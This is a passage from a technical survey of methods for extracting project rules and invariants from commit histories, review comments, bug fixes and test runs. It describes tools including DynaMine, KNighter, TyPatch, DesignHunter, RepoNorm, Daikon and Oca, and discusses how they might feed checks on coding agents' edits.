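Co-change rules identify which places to edit, but not what the code there should do. In *DynaMine*, also from 2005, Livshits and Zimmermann mined the function calls that developers add. Both of their test projects use Java, where a function that belongs to an object is called a method. They reasoned that if developers repeatedly add two method calls in the same change, the program may need both.

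```text
Foo.java, revision 12    + addListener    + removeListener
Bar.java, revision 47    + addListener    + removeListener    + println
Qux.java, revision 41    + addListener
Qux.java, revision 42    + removeListener
```

A listener is an object that is notified of events, and a program that never removes one may waste memory. The first two revisions suggest that the calls to add and remove a listener belong together. The second also contains an unrelated call that prints text, which would form a false pair with `addListener` if the two appeared together often enough. In the third file, a developer added the calls in separate revisions, perhaps after noticing that the second call was missing. Plain association mining would not count this file, even though it may be the best evidence that the rule matters.

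DynaMine first compares the parsed code of successive revisions to find the calls that each one added. It then filters out likely noise by skipping the first version of every file, where hundreds of calls arrive at once, and ignoring any method to which developers added more than 100 calls. In Eclipse, they had added 9,054 calls to `equals`. DynaMine can also group calls by the object they act on, which separates the listener calls from the printing call. Without these filters, the mining did not finish even on jEdit, a text editor and the smaller of the two test projects.

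The next stage ranks the pairs. Regular ranking multiplies the confidence of a ⇒ b by the confidence of b ⇒ a. Corrective ranking first favours pairs whose calls developers added at least once in a one-line change. Livshits and Zimmermann cite an earlier study in which fewer than 2.5% of one-line changes added functionality, so most such changes are probably fixes. Under corrective ranking, the single `removeListener` call added in revision 42 counts in its pair's favour.

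A person can review the ranked list and choose which patterns to test. The history shows that several methods belong together, but not in what order or how often the program must call them, so a person also has to supply that part of the rule. DynaMine then adds recording code to the program, runs it and counts the number of times each pattern held (v) and failed (e). With a threshold α equal to v/10 or 100, whichever is smaller, it sorts the patterns as follows:

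- A usage pattern held more than 5 times and failed fewer than α times.
- An error pattern held more than 5 times and failed at least α times, but no more than 2v times.
- Any other pattern is unlikely to be a rule.

For instance, `addListener` and `removeListener` matched 143 times and failed to match 140 times in Eclipse. The 140 failures exceed the threshold of 14.3, so this is an error pattern, a probable rule that the code often breaks.

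Livshits and Zimmermann tested 56 patterns from Eclipse and jEdit. While the programs ran for a few minutes, 32 of the patterns occurred, and 21 of those qualified as usage or error patterns. They counted 263 violations after merging repeated failures at the same places in the code. Pairs from the corrective ranking accounted for 222 violations, and pairs from the regular ranking for 32. Many pairs in the regular ranking had a confidence of 1 in both directions, which means developers always added the two calls together and had probably left few mistakes. An agent might not always add both calls, so these pairs could still be useful in an edit gate.

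The violations are only possible bugs. In the paper's table, about 60 of them concern pairs that DynaMine classed as unlikely to be rules. One of the confirmed error patterns is also false. In jEdit, `contentInserted` runs when someone adds text and `contentRemoved` runs when someone deletes it, and Livshits and Zimmermann point out that there is no reason for the two to match. The thresholds can also exclude real rules, because they reject any rule that the program breaks more than twice as often as it follows.

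DynaMine can express longer sequences as well as pairs. In Eclipse's Java code formatter, a call to `enterAlignment` should be followed by `exitAlignment`, with an optional `redoAlignment` between them. This sequence held 885 times and failed 17 times, at nine places in the code. A checker for ordering properties could use it almost unchanged.

Some rules take several commits to follow, and DynaMine can't connect those commits. In a doctoral thesis, Herzig (2013) looked for patterns that span several commits in four open-source histories. The resulting prototype recommended remaining work with a precision of 60% to 72%.

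The support threshold, which was four in DynaMine's experiments, is a more serious problem for safety rules. Developers may correct a refund limit or a broken permission check once and never touch it again. Such a rule stays below the threshold, however much harm a violation would do.

### Building a checker from one fix

A bug fix can supply a rule on its own, because it comes with one version that breaks the rule and one that follows it. Consider a simplified fix from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system:

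```c
item = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);
if (!item)                  /* the fix adds this check */
    return -ENOMEM;
item->count = 0;
```

The function `devm_kzalloc` reserves memory for a device driver. If it fails, it returns a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, and using that address can crash the system. The invariant is that kernel code must check the result before using it. A checker that has learned this invariant should warn about the old version of the code but not the new one.

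Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, automated this process with a language model. The checkers run in the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool that explores possible paths through C code without executing it. KNighter works in four stages:

1. The model reads the commit message, the diff and the whole of the changed function, and describes the bug pattern.
2. It plans how a checker could detect the pattern.
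3. It writes the checker and repairs any errors that stop it from compiling.
4. KNighter runs the checker on the files from before and after the fix. It accepts the checker if the number of warnings falls and fewer than 50 remain.

The acceptance test is fairly loose, since a checker that produced 40 warnings before the fix and 39 after it would pass. KNighter therefore scans the whole kernel with each accepted checker and has a second model examine five of the warnings. If too many look false, a model revises the checker. An early version of one checker failed to recognise `if (unlikely(!pmx))` as a null check because the kernel's `unlikely()` marker surrounded the condition. The revised checker had to ignore this correct code and still detect the original bug.

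Yang and colleagues started from 61 fixes and obtained 39 valid checkers, of which 37 also passed the kernel-wide scan, some after revision. Writing the checkers cost about $0.24 per fix. These checkers, and others written from another 100 fixes for null-pointer bugs, found 92 new bugs that had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of the bugs and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. Smatch, an established checker for the kernel, found none of the bugs included in the researchers' comparison. It had no rule that `devm_kzalloc` can return null, which is the kind of project-specific knowledge that a fix records.

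Of the 90 reports that a model had classified as bugs, 29 (32.2%) were false. The share of false reports was much higher without this filtering. In a separate sample of 79 unfiltered reports from the valid checkers, only 7 were true. The model kept all 7 but also let through 22 false ones. An edit gate that used such checkers would therefore need either a model to review the warnings or much more precise checkers.

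### Finding the rule in a tangled fix

The model also has to identify which part of a diff is the fix, because a tangled commit mixes unrelated changes, such as a correction and reformatting. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) used 212 changed lines from an older, hand-labelled collection of bug-fix commits in Java projects. Of these, 49 (23%) contributed to the fix, 79 belonged to tests and 32 to documentation. The original annotators had not agreed on another 42. Tests and documentation often accompany a fix for good reason, so these lines are not all noise, but a miner that treated every changed line as part of the rule would usually be wrong.

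Running a checker on the code from before and after the commit gives some protection. A checker built around a reformatted line may still separate these two versions, because the reformatting happened in the same commit, but it will probably not separate buggy code from correct code elsewhere. The kernel-wide scan is therefore more likely to expose the mistake.

### Separating the rule from the analysis

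Many of KNighter's failures came from the checker's code rather than from misunderstanding the fix. Yang and colleagues blamed the code for 13 of the 22 fixes that produced no valid checker. In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) examined KNighter's 20 attempts, using two newer models, to write a checker for one missing null check. Every plan identified the missing check and every checker compiled, but only 2 checkers could distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one. One checker failed because it lost track of a pointer that the program stored under one name and used under another.

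With TyPatch, the model writes only a short rule, and a shared program does the difficult analysis for every rule. The rule is a typestate, which describes the states that an object can be in and the events that move it between them:

```text
Untracked   -- devm_kzalloc returns a pointer -->     MaybeNull
MaybeNull   -- a check finds that it isn't null -->   NonNull
MaybeNull   -- the program uses the pointer -->       Bug
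```

TyPatch checks that every function named in the rule appears in the evidence from the fix and that the listed events can lead to the bug state. Wang and colleagues compared both systems on the same 38 fixes, before any model filtered the reports.

| Model | System | Fixes that gave a rule or checker | Reports | True reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | TyPatch | 31 | 4,584 | 214 | 4.67% |
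| | KNighter | 27 | 4,804 | 15 | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | TyPatch | 25 | 1,735 | 158 | 9.11% |
| | KNighter | 23 | 2,178 | 58 | 2.66% |

TyPatch also used about 90% fewer tokens to build its rules. In a larger test with 100 fixes and three models, it found 559 distinct bugs in one version of Linux. Kernel developers have confirmed 121 of them, and the researchers judged the rest to be bugs from their own reading of the code. Between 7.6% and 8.7% of the unfiltered reports were real bugs.

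Most of these false alarms came from rules that described the original bug correctly but also matched too much other code. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 249 rules from the larger test and judged that 236 preserved the meaning of the original fix. The other 13 produced only 340 of the about 14,000 reports from the three models' rules, and one of those 340 was true. In the smaller comparison, one GPT-5.5 rule produced 1,753 reports because it treated a bug involving simultaneous operations as a simple sequence.

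These rates come from scans of a large body of existing code. A gate could run the same rules before and after an agent's edit and report only the new warnings, so the agent would not see thousands of old ones. Neither study measured how many of the new warnings would be false.

### Changes whose reason lies outside the diff

TyPatch declines to write a rule when a fix depends on numerical limits. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, describe such a fix in a Linux graphics driver. The array `links` has N entries, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and the loop reads two neighbouring entries at a time:

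```c
for (i = 0; i < N; i++)          /* before the fix */
for (i = 0; i < N - 1; i++)      /* after the fix  */
    compare(links[i], links[i + 1]);
```

Under the old limit, `i` reaches N − 1 and the program reads entry N, which is past the end of the array. The diff shows the new limit, but the array's size and the reason for the change are elsewhere in the code. A checker that KNighter wrote warned whenever code read `links[i + 1]` without an `if` statement guarding it, so it warned about the code both before and after the change.

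Yi and colleagues' system, SemWeaver, gives the model information from inside the analyser, such as a map of the function's loops and branches. The revised checker compared the highest position the loop can read with the size of the array. It was right on all 114 small programs the researchers wrote around this pattern, while the checker from KNighter's own revision process was right on 56.

The improvement was smaller across 39 checkers for different fixes. Of these, 23 detected their original bug after SemWeaver revised them, compared with 15 after KNighter did. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.448 to 0.575. Those scores imply that the checkers also warned about more of the fixed versions, 18 instead of 13, so part of the gain came from checkers that warned more readily. Information from inside the analyser may also matter less than the example suggests. With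 that information, SemWeaver made eight silent checkers detect their bugs, compared with six without it, though not always the same ones.

Similar work exists outside the kernel. *QLCoder* (2025) describes a system that turns published security flaws into queries for CodeQL, a tool that searches code as if it were a database. Its queries had an F1 score of 0.7, compared with 0.073 for CodeQL's existing queries. The comparison probably favours the new queries, because the system wrote each one for a known flaw.

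The refund rule would be harder to learn than any of these. A model could easily learn from the old fix that the refund function must compare total refunds with the original charge, but it would also have to recognise that the same rule covers the agent's bulk refunds. The diff of that fix contains nothing about bulk refunds, though the commit message or the review discussion might state the rule in general terms.

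## Extracting rules from code reviews and source with language models

Reviewers usually give a reason when they ask for a change, so review comments can supply the general rule that a diff leaves out. Counting repeated phrases won't find these rules, because reviewers rarely word the same objection the same way. A comment may also raise several concerns, and the argument for one rule may be spread across several pull requests. A language model can extract rules from these discussions, and it can also infer unwritten conventions from source code. Both methods produce many rules, some of which are wrong.

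### Design constraints from review comments

Yu and colleagues built DesignHunter to extract the constraints in SWE-Shield. For each issue, it starts from the pull request that resolved the issue and the project's 20 most similar pull requests, based on their titles and the files they changed.

A review thread can contain hundreds of comments, and language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. DesignHunter therefore cuts each thread into windows of six comments. The model receives the previous window as background but extracts suggestions only from the current one. It lists the problems participants raise, drops procedural requests such as "please rebase", and records each remaining suggestion with the reasons given for it. It then checks that everything it recorded comes from the comments.

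Contributors don't adopt every suggestion, so DesignHunter next looks for its effect on the code:

1. It finds the lines of code that the reviewer was commenting on.
2. It compares the first and final versions of the patch. If no change touches those lines, the suggestion counts as not adopted.
3. Otherwise, it extracts the code from before and after the change. A model judges whether the old code goes against the suggestion and the new code follows it.
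4. If so, the model also writes a condition that states when the advice applies.

If a reviewer comments on the line `except OSError:` and the final patch replaces it with `except BlockingIOError:`, DesignHunter counts the suggestion as adopted because the line changed in the way the reviewer wanted. It would miss the adoption if the contributor met the objection by adding code elsewhere. DesignHunter keeps suggestions it marks as not adopted, because they may describe an alternative or explain a trade-off.

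The second stage groups suggestions that address the same problem. DesignHunter gives each pair a score:

similarity = 0.8 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review record

Similarity of meaning depends mostly on how two suggestions describe the problem, and less on their proposed solutions. Closeness is 1.0 for suggestions from the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small bonuses for the same file or a similar date. Two suggestions need a combined score of at least 0.6 to be grouped. Without the bonuses, suggestions from different pull requests need a similarity of meaning of at least 0.75, while those from the same thread need only 0.5.

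A model then works through the groups from smallest to largest and decides at each step whether to merge the suggestions or keep them separate. The result is a constraint in SWE-Shield's format. For the Django issue about duplicate results, the problem would be how to remove the duplicates, and the options would be `distinct()`, `dict.fromkeys()` and `Exists()`. Every option must trace back to at least one original suggestion, which makes it harder for the model to invent options.

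### How many constraints survived checking

DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints, too many for Yu and colleagues to check in full. Two experienced developers examined a random sample of 374 and found 90.4% valid. At that rate, about 1,000 of the full set would be invalid.

Annotators also checked the automatically proposed links between issues and constraints. They kept 1,787 of the 2,458 pairs (73%), which make up the published benchmark. They rejected pairs whose constraint lacked explicit evidence, was too vague to verify against code, or was sound but irrelevant to the issue. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 671 rejected pairs failed for each reason, so the 27% rejection rate is not an error rate for the extraction.

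The matching also used information that an edit gate would not have. Some constraints came from the review of the same pull request that resolved the issue. The tool matched others by comparing them with the accepted patch. Neither the review nor the patch exists when an agent starts work on an open issue. A gate would have to use constraints from earlier reviews and match them to the agent's patch, which may change the wrong files. SWE-Shield therefore measures whether agents respect constraints that reviewers cared about, but doesn't show how many of those constraints a tool could have learned in time.

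### Rules from documents and source code

RepoNorm, built by He and colleagues, relies mainly on a project's current files. Its rules have four parts (behaviour, scope, condition and exception), and it finds candidate rules in two ways.

The explicit route covers rules that the project has written down. A program collects contribution guides, configuration files and automated workflows, and a model proposes other files worth reading. A model then turns statements in these files into candidate rules. RepoNorm confirms that each quotation appears in the source and uses a separate model check to judge whether the quotation supports the whole rule. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" doesn't support a rule about existing tests. Similarly, a single command in a workflow file doesn't prove a project-wide requirement.

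The implicit route looks for habits in the code. In Jinja, RepoNorm started from two filters that deal with empty input in different ways but return the same kind of result. In simplified form:

```python
def first(environment, seq):
    try:
        return next(iter(seq))
    except StopIteration:
        return environment.undefined()

def random(environment, seq):
    try:
        return choice(seq)
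    except IndexError:
        return environment.undefined()
```

From these observations, a model generated a candidate rule that every filter reducing a sequence to a single value does the same. Two examples are weak support for such a broad rule, so RepoNorm tests it on a defined set of code. It writes a query that lists every function in Jinja's filter file and a question to ask about each one: does it reduce a sequence to one value, and if so, what does it return for empty input?

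RepoNorm classifies each function it inspects as supporting the rule, contradicting it, falling outside it, or unclear. If the query matches too many functions to inspect them all, RepoNorm inspects a sample and records how many it left out. A rule that held in all 20 inspected functions is less certain if the query matched 200 functions than if it matched only those 20.

Five filters supported the Jinja rule, but RepoNorm doesn't treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence because they share a helper function. `sum` and `join` contradicted the rule, so RepoNorm narrowed it and checked again. It allows only one such refinement at this stage, since repeated narrowing might make almost any guess true by excluding each exception in turn.

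Even one refinement can hide a mistake in the existing code. The behaviour of `sum` is deliberate, so excluding it made the rule more accurate. But if a filter crashed on empty input because of an old bug, it would also be a counterexample, and a narrower rule might exclude it too. In the payments service, the faulty bulk-refund function, once in the code, is a counterexample to the rule that refunds must never exceed the charge. Current code alone doesn't show whether a counterexample is an exception or a violation. A model examines the counterexamples before RepoNorm refines a rule, but the decision depends on the model's interpretation of the code.

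### How much weight history carries

A final verification step accepts each candidate from either route, rejects it or leaves it for review. The model that judges the harder cases receives the evidence but not the previous stage's overall verdict, so that the verdict doesn't bias its judgment.

At this point, RepoNorm searches Git history, but only to answer a specific question about a candidate rule. One question about the Jinja rule was whether it still held after the maintainers moved the asynchronous filters next to the ordinary ones. RepoNorm found that change in the filter file's past commits. The asynchronous version of `first` had kept its error handler and still returned "undefined", which supported applying the rule to both versions.

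Repository history alone can't establish or overturn a rule. RepoNorm accepts a rule only if current files support it, the required checks are complete and no important conflict remains. It rejects a rule only if current evidence contradicts the core of the rule. For example, the present code would contradict a rule that `sum` must return "undefined". If an old commit conflicts with a rule, RepoNorm only rechecks the current evidence. If a decision depends on a historical question that the search can't answer, the rule stays in review.

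He and colleagues present this as the system's policy without giving an explicit reason. One likely reason is that a commit records what the developers wanted at the time, and they may have changed their minds since. A drawback is that RepoNorm could not have accepted a rule against Django's reverted `distinct()` fix from the history alone. He and colleagues also didn't test the system without its history search, so the search's contribution to the results is unknown.

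The verifier can refine a rule further. For example, Jinja's `last` filter works only on input that Python can read in reverse. If a candidate rule specifies the "undefined" result for any input that a program can loop over, the verifier can add the missing condition. RepoNorm then gathers evidence again for the revised rule.

### Precision and coverage

He and colleagues assessed two versions of RepoNorm's output. The default package contains only the rules the system accepted. The larger package also includes undecided candidates that a separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed and approved.

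| Measure | Default package | After automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, over 14 project versions | 1,990 | 6,277 |
| Sampled entries judged correct | 258 of 300 (86.00%) | 451 of 600 (75.17%) |
| Reference rules fully covered | 35 of 160 (21.88%) | 84 of 160 (52.50%) |
| Reference rules fully or partly covered | 63 of 160 (39.38%) | 125 of 160 (78.13%) |

The reference rules are the 160 in RepoNormBench. The default package is more precise because RepoNorm leaves out undecided candidates, but many of those were true. If the samples are representative, the review added about 3,000 correct entries and 1,280 incorrect ones, so about 30% of the additions were wrong, compared with 14% of the original entries.

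An edit gate built on the larger package would guard more of the project but also block more good changes. He and colleagues counted an entry as incorrect if any part of it was inaccurate, so a rule that described the right behaviour but omitted an exception failed. Such an entry may still be useful as advice, because an agent can read the attached evidence and recognise an unusual case. A gate, however, would apply the rule as written and reject a legitimate exception.

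A model, GPT-6 Astra, also graded all 900 sampled entries. Two people independently reassessed 140 of them and agreed with each other on 126. Their shared verdict matched the model's on 114 of those 126 (90.48%). This match rate leaves out the 14 entries on which the two people disagreed, which are probably among the hardest. The precision figures could therefore be off by several percentage points in either direction.

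The coverage figures have a different weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped compile the reference rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol also chose the additions to the larger package. If these models find some types of rule more readily than others, the measured coverage may be too high.

A low-cost model produced each default package in about nine minutes, using at least ten million tokens. A project can reuse the package for many tasks. The source analysis supports only Python. In a codebase much larger than the six test projects, RepoNorm might exhaust its inspection budget before finding the decisive counterexample.

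### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

DesignHunter and RepoNorm extract rules whether or not an agent would have broken them. *Learning to Commit* describes a method that begins with what the agent gets wrong. It takes past commits in date order and repeats four steps for each one:

1. A model writes a task description from the commit. The description says what to change and why, but omits file names, function names and the solution.
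2. The agent receives the code from before the commit and attempts the task.
3. The agent sees the developer's real diff and compares it with its own attempt. It looks at which files each changed, how the logic works, which internal functions they used, and the coding style.
4. The agent updates a document of "skills", which are short written lessons. It can add a skill, revise one, or retire one that the new commit contradicts.

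For example, the agent might write its own loop to retry a failed network request where the developer called an existing project helper. The agent would then record in a document that network code should use the helper. It carries this document into the next attempt, so it can check the lesson against later commits.

This method spends little effort on rules that the agent already follows. However, two different patches may both be good solutions, so the agent might turn a developer's arbitrary choice into a rule. Unlike RepoNorm, the method doesn't search the rest of the code for counterexamples, so a false skill can remain until another commit happens to contradict it.

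The experiment used one internal repository of software for training AI models by reinforcement learning. The researchers selected 24 commits from its history for learning and 7 later ones for testing. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the test tasks with and without the skills. The researchers tried four ways of learning. The agent studied the commits either one at a time or in parallel, and it used either all 24 or only those in the same category as the test task.

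| Way of learning | File overlap with skills | File overlap without | Extra length with skills | Extra length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, all commits | 80% | 61% | 69% | 159% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% | 62% | 88% |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% | 80% | 106% |
| One at a time, same category | 71% | 71% | 122% | 113% |

File overlap is the number of files that both the agent and the developer changed, divided by the number that either changed. If the agent edits files A and B and the developer edits B and C, the overlap is one third. Extra length is how much longer, on average, the agent's patch was than the developer's.

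Skills improved both measures in three of the four conditions, but seven tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect confidently. The agent without skills had the same information in every condition, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72%. Chance variation of that size could account for much of the improvement. A single task can also move the average by 14 percentage points. In one case, the agent with skills edited exactly the right file to fix a bug in shared random-number generation, while the agent without skills edited an unrelated one.

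Two language models also compared the patches in pairs. The agent with skills won more than half of the comparisons under both judges in only two of the four conditions. In one of those, learning in parallel from the same category, its logic was closer to the developer's (it won 50% of comparisons and lost 25%) and its code had less redundancy (54% to 41%). It did worse on coding style, winning 27% and losing 38%, even though the skills record style. All of these measures assess how closely the agent's patch resembles the developer's, not whether the agent's patch worked or preserved an invariant.

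### Searching history for guidance

Searching commit messages for telltale words takes much less computation. *CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula and colleagues, 2026) uses nine text patterns and no language model to extract phrases around words such as "must", "never" and "workaround". One extracted rule, from Requests, a Python library for web requests, is that certain links in the documentation must have a label.

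The patterns matched 1,167 statements in 25,000 commits from five projects. Of these, 928 came from Redis, a database whose developers write long commit messages. In a sample of 40 statements from the two Python projects, 21 were useful and 17 were fragments that didn't make sense on their own.

Chukkapalli and colleagues then tested whether the extracts helped a model identify which files and functions to change for 200 past bug fixes. The patterns alone returned nothing for about 98% of the fixes, so they added a fallback that stores a short summary of each commit. With the fallback, the model's answers scored 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.703 without history and 0.733 with a keyword search of the commit messages. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. History appeared to help with the bugs the model had handled badly without it, but scores chosen for being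 low tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

JetBrains' *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture* describes CommitAtlas, an internal tool that uses a language model to read repository history. The developers of TeamCity, a continuous-integration product, had asked an agent to move several classes from an old database interface to a new one. The agent's code used the new calls and passed the tests, but the agent had copied the old error handling and data flow from the surrounding code.

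In CommitAtlas, a model describes each commit from its message and diff. An agent can then ask how to carry out a particular migration and receive a short guide with examples from accepted commits. The tool gives weight to recent changes, so it can recommend a new interface even if the old one is still more common in the code. JetBrains reports fewer rejected pull requests but gives no figures.

A short commit history can also mislead an agent. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) let an agent search past commits for clues about where to fix a bug. This improved results overall but made them worse in projects with short histories.

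All three tools supply information for the current task. An edit gate needs a rule that stays the same across edits, so someone would still have to extract one from the tools' answers.

### Which rules can become checkers

He and colleagues showed that ordinary code can test many project rules, at least in part. With help from models, they wrote checks for their reference rules. Some checks ran the program to test its behaviour and public functions. Others used existing tools for formatting and type annotations, or searched the patch for new tests, changelog entries and documentation. But RepoNorm doesn't write checks. The reference set may also contain fewer vague rules than a typical project has, because the researchers wanted rules they could score automatically.

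Most extracted rules have a part that code can test and a part that needs a person or a model:

| Extracted rule | What code can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Jinja filters that select an element return "undefined" for empty input | Call the known filters with an empty list | Whether a new filter selects an element |
| Code changes need a changelog entry | Whether the diff adds an entry | Whether the entry is accurate |
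| New tests use pytest | Whether a new test file uses another framework | Usually nothing |
| Reuse the project's minimum and maximum functions | Whether the patch calls them | Whether other new code does the same job |
| Choose a suitable way to remove duplicate database results | Whether the patch uses a given method | Which method suits the query |

As with the Jinja filters, testing for the behaviour a rule requires is often easier than testing whether the rule applies. A model could decide whether the rule applies, and ordinary code could then test the behaviour. The model's mistakes would affect which checks run, but it couldn't approve a filter that had failed one.

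When a rule's condition requires a choice between designs, ordinary code can check little of it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a rule about making an operation asynchronous, where a checker that recognised only one code structure would reject other valid ones. They still suggest that checkers written with a model's help could cover some constraints.

For each adopted suggestion, DesignHunter stores the code from before and after the change, which can be used to test such checkers. A correct checker should report a violation in the old code and none in the new. KNighter applies a similar test to kernel fixes, and its results show the test's limits, because many checkers that could tell a buggy version from its fix raised false alarms across the rest of the kernel.

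## Inferring invariants from test runs

Running a program shows the values its variables actually take, which its code, commits and reviews don't contain. Likely invariants inferred from those values are already in a form a computer can test, so nobody has to turn a written rule into a checker.

### How Daikon works

Daikon is the most widely used tool for inferring invariants from test runs. In their 2001 paper, Ernst and colleagues describe a method that amounts to six steps:

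1. Add recording code to the program at each program point.
2. Run the tests. Each time execution reaches a program point, the recording code saves the values of the variables there as one sample.
3. Add derived variables, which are expressions that may matter even if the program never computes them, such as an array's length or the sum of its elements.
4. Fill in a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x is never zero", "x ≤ y" and "y = ax + b", with every suitable variable or combination of variables.
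5. Check each candidate against the samples in turn, and discard it at the first sample that contradicts it.
6. Remove survivors that could easily have held by chance.

A function adapted from the paper shows how this works:

```python
def increase(counter, y):
    counter.value += y
    return counter.value
```

Suppose the tests produce these samples:

| Value before | y | Value after | Returned |
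|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The candidate "the value before is constant" fails at the second row. For the template after = a × before + b, the first two rows give a = 1 and b = 1, and the remaining rows agree. Three of the surviving properties are that `y` is always 1, that the value grows by 1, and that the function returns the new value. Only the last is true in general, because the value grows by `y` and every test set `y` to 1.

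Most false candidates fail early, so Daikon spends most of its time on the candidates that survive. The running time still grows with the square of the number of variables at a program point, because many templates compare pairs of variables. The version Ernst and colleagues described in 2007 has 75 templates. It omits invariants that follow from others. For example, if it reports `top <= length - 1`, it doesn't add `top < length`.

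Daikon can't propose a property that has no template. To limit computation and complexity, the 2001 version left out linear relationships among four variables and the balancing rules of certain trees. Users can add their own templates, but they have to know what kind of property to look for.

Ernst and colleagues also tried the inferred invariants on a real change. Two programmers had to add an operator to an undocumented 563-line C program for searching and replacing text. They believed a certain loop ran on every call, but one invariant allowed for cases where it didn't. The recorded values for those cases showed that the program was writing past the end of an array, a fault the tests had triggered without failing.

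After the programmers finished, Ernst and colleagues inferred the invariants again. Most were unchanged, and some of the differences confirmed that the new code worked as intended. The same comparison could help someone review a coding agent's edit, since an invariant that disappears points to behaviour the edit changed.

### The chance test

A property that holds in three samples may be a coincidence. Daikon therefore calculates how likely the property would be if the values were random. Suppose a variable's observed values lie in a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but zero itself never appears. If every number in the range is equally likely, the chance of missing zero in s samples is:

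(1 − 1/r)^s

For a variable that ranges from −50 to 49, r is 100, and the chance falls slowly:

| Samples | Chance that zero never appears |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 300 | 4.9% |
| 458 | 1.002% |
| 459 | 0.992% |

With a limit of 1%, which the 2001 paper uses for its examples, Daikon would need 459 samples before it reported that the variable is never zero. For a variable with a range of 10, it would need only 44.

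This test only helps decide which properties are worth reporting. Passing it doesn't mean an invariant has a 99% chance of being true. Ernst and colleagues recommend a limit much lower than 1% for practical use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1% could report thousands of coincidences.

The calculation also assumes that samples are independent, which isn't always true in a program. In their first Daikon paper, from 1999, Ernst and colleagues ran a program that adds up the elements of an array on 100 random arrays. Daikon reported that the first element was never zero at the start of the program's loop, which was false because any element could have been zero. The observed values ran from −99 to 96, a range of 196 values, which gives a 60% chance that 100 samples would all miss zero. But the loop ran many times for each array, so Daikon counted 1,107 samples, for which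 the formula gives about 0.35%. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon to count a variable's value again only after the program had set the variable again.

More test runs can't expose a false invariant if they all share the property that produced it. In the online shop whose tests always use euros, another thousand purchases in euros would make `currency == "EUR"` look better supported. Similarly, the array program's test arrays had between 7 and 13 elements, so Daikon reported that range as an invariant. On a second set of arrays, whose lengths and values followed a different distribution, Daikon's output almost exactly matched the textbook's specification for the program. Daikon also found a requirement the textbook had omitted, that the stated length must match the array's real length.

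### Oca: candidates from a language model

Oca, Arvan and colleagues' tool for Java programs, replaces the templates with a language model. GPT-4.1 mini, a low-cost model, reads the code and proposes up to five candidate invariants for each method's entry and exit. A candidate can be any true-or-false Java expression. Oca then runs the project's tests to try to falsify the candidates.

Daikon missed the property that Oca found in Spring's conversion method, and reported only that the method leaves one of its object's fields alone.

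Arvan and colleagues tested several ways of prompting the model. The prompt that produced the most invariants that held included one or two worked examples and the names and documentation of the fields and methods in the same class. When the prompt instead contained sample inputs and outputs from a test run, the model sometimes proposed ranges that merely described those values. So a model can also overfit to the tests if its prompt includes their data.

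Oca discards candidates that are always true, such as "A or not A", and any that use unavailable variables or create new objects. It inserts the rest into the program and compiles it. If a candidate causes an error, Oca removes it and compiles the program again.

### Checking a candidate safely

Each inserted candidate sits inside a probe, which in simplified form looks like this:

```python
def probe(id, candidate):
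    if disabled[id] or evaluating:
        return
    evaluating = True
    try:
        ok = candidate()
    except Exception:
        ok = False
    finally:
        evaluating = False
    if not ok:
        record_falsified(id)
        disabled[id] = True
```

The program continues even when a candidate is false or causes an exception. An ordinary `assert` would stop the test at the first false candidate and hide the results of the others.

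Daikon's templates only compare recorded values, while Oca's candidates run as code inside the program and can change its state. For example, a candidate might check that a queue has a next item by calling a method that removes the item. The program would then behave differently, and the tests could falsify a true invariant or confirm a false one. Tools that try to prove in advance that code has no side effects reject too many harmless methods, so Oca relies on the tests to reveal side effects.

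If a test fails after Oca inserts the probes, it looks for the cause with delta debugging, a method that repeatedly reruns the test with fewer candidates. Suppose the test evaluated eight candidates and the sixth removes an item from a queue:

1. With candidates 1 to 4 active, the test passes.
2. With 5 to 8 active, it fails.
3. With 5 and 6 active, it fails.
4. With only 5 active, it passes.
5. With only 6 active, it fails, so candidate 6 is the cause.

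Sometimes two candidates cause a failure only together. The method then removes smaller groups until dropping any remaining candidate would make the failure disappear. Oca disables the remaining set and reruns the tests to confirm that they pass. Oca can't detect a side effect that doesn't make any test fail. Tests that fail at random would also make its results unreliable, so Arvan and colleagues first removed such tests with another tool.

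A harmless candidate can cause problems if it calls a method that contains probes. For example, a candidate for Spring's conversion method might call the conversion service again with arguments that no real caller would use. The probes inside the service would then test their own candidates on an artificial input. Two probes could also trigger each other forever. The `evaluating` flag prevents both problems by making any probe reached during a candidate's evaluation return immediately. Each thread (a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others) has its own flag.

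A candidate can also call a method that never finishes. Oca stops a run that produces no output for too long or exceeds its time budget. It then disables the candidate it was evaluating and restarts with twice the budget, up to a fixed limit. If a run reaches that limit while no candidate is active, Oca disables the most recent one. This may discard a candidate that didn't cause the delay, but it lets the process continue.

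### Oca compared with Daikon

Arvan and colleagues ran both tools on 11 Java projects. Some of the comparisons use smaller samples.

| Measure | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among sampled invariants | 9 of 50 (18%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Real bugs exposed | 9 of 25 (36%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Invariants that call one of the project's own methods | 28% | None |
| Invariants that relate more than three variables | 5% | None |
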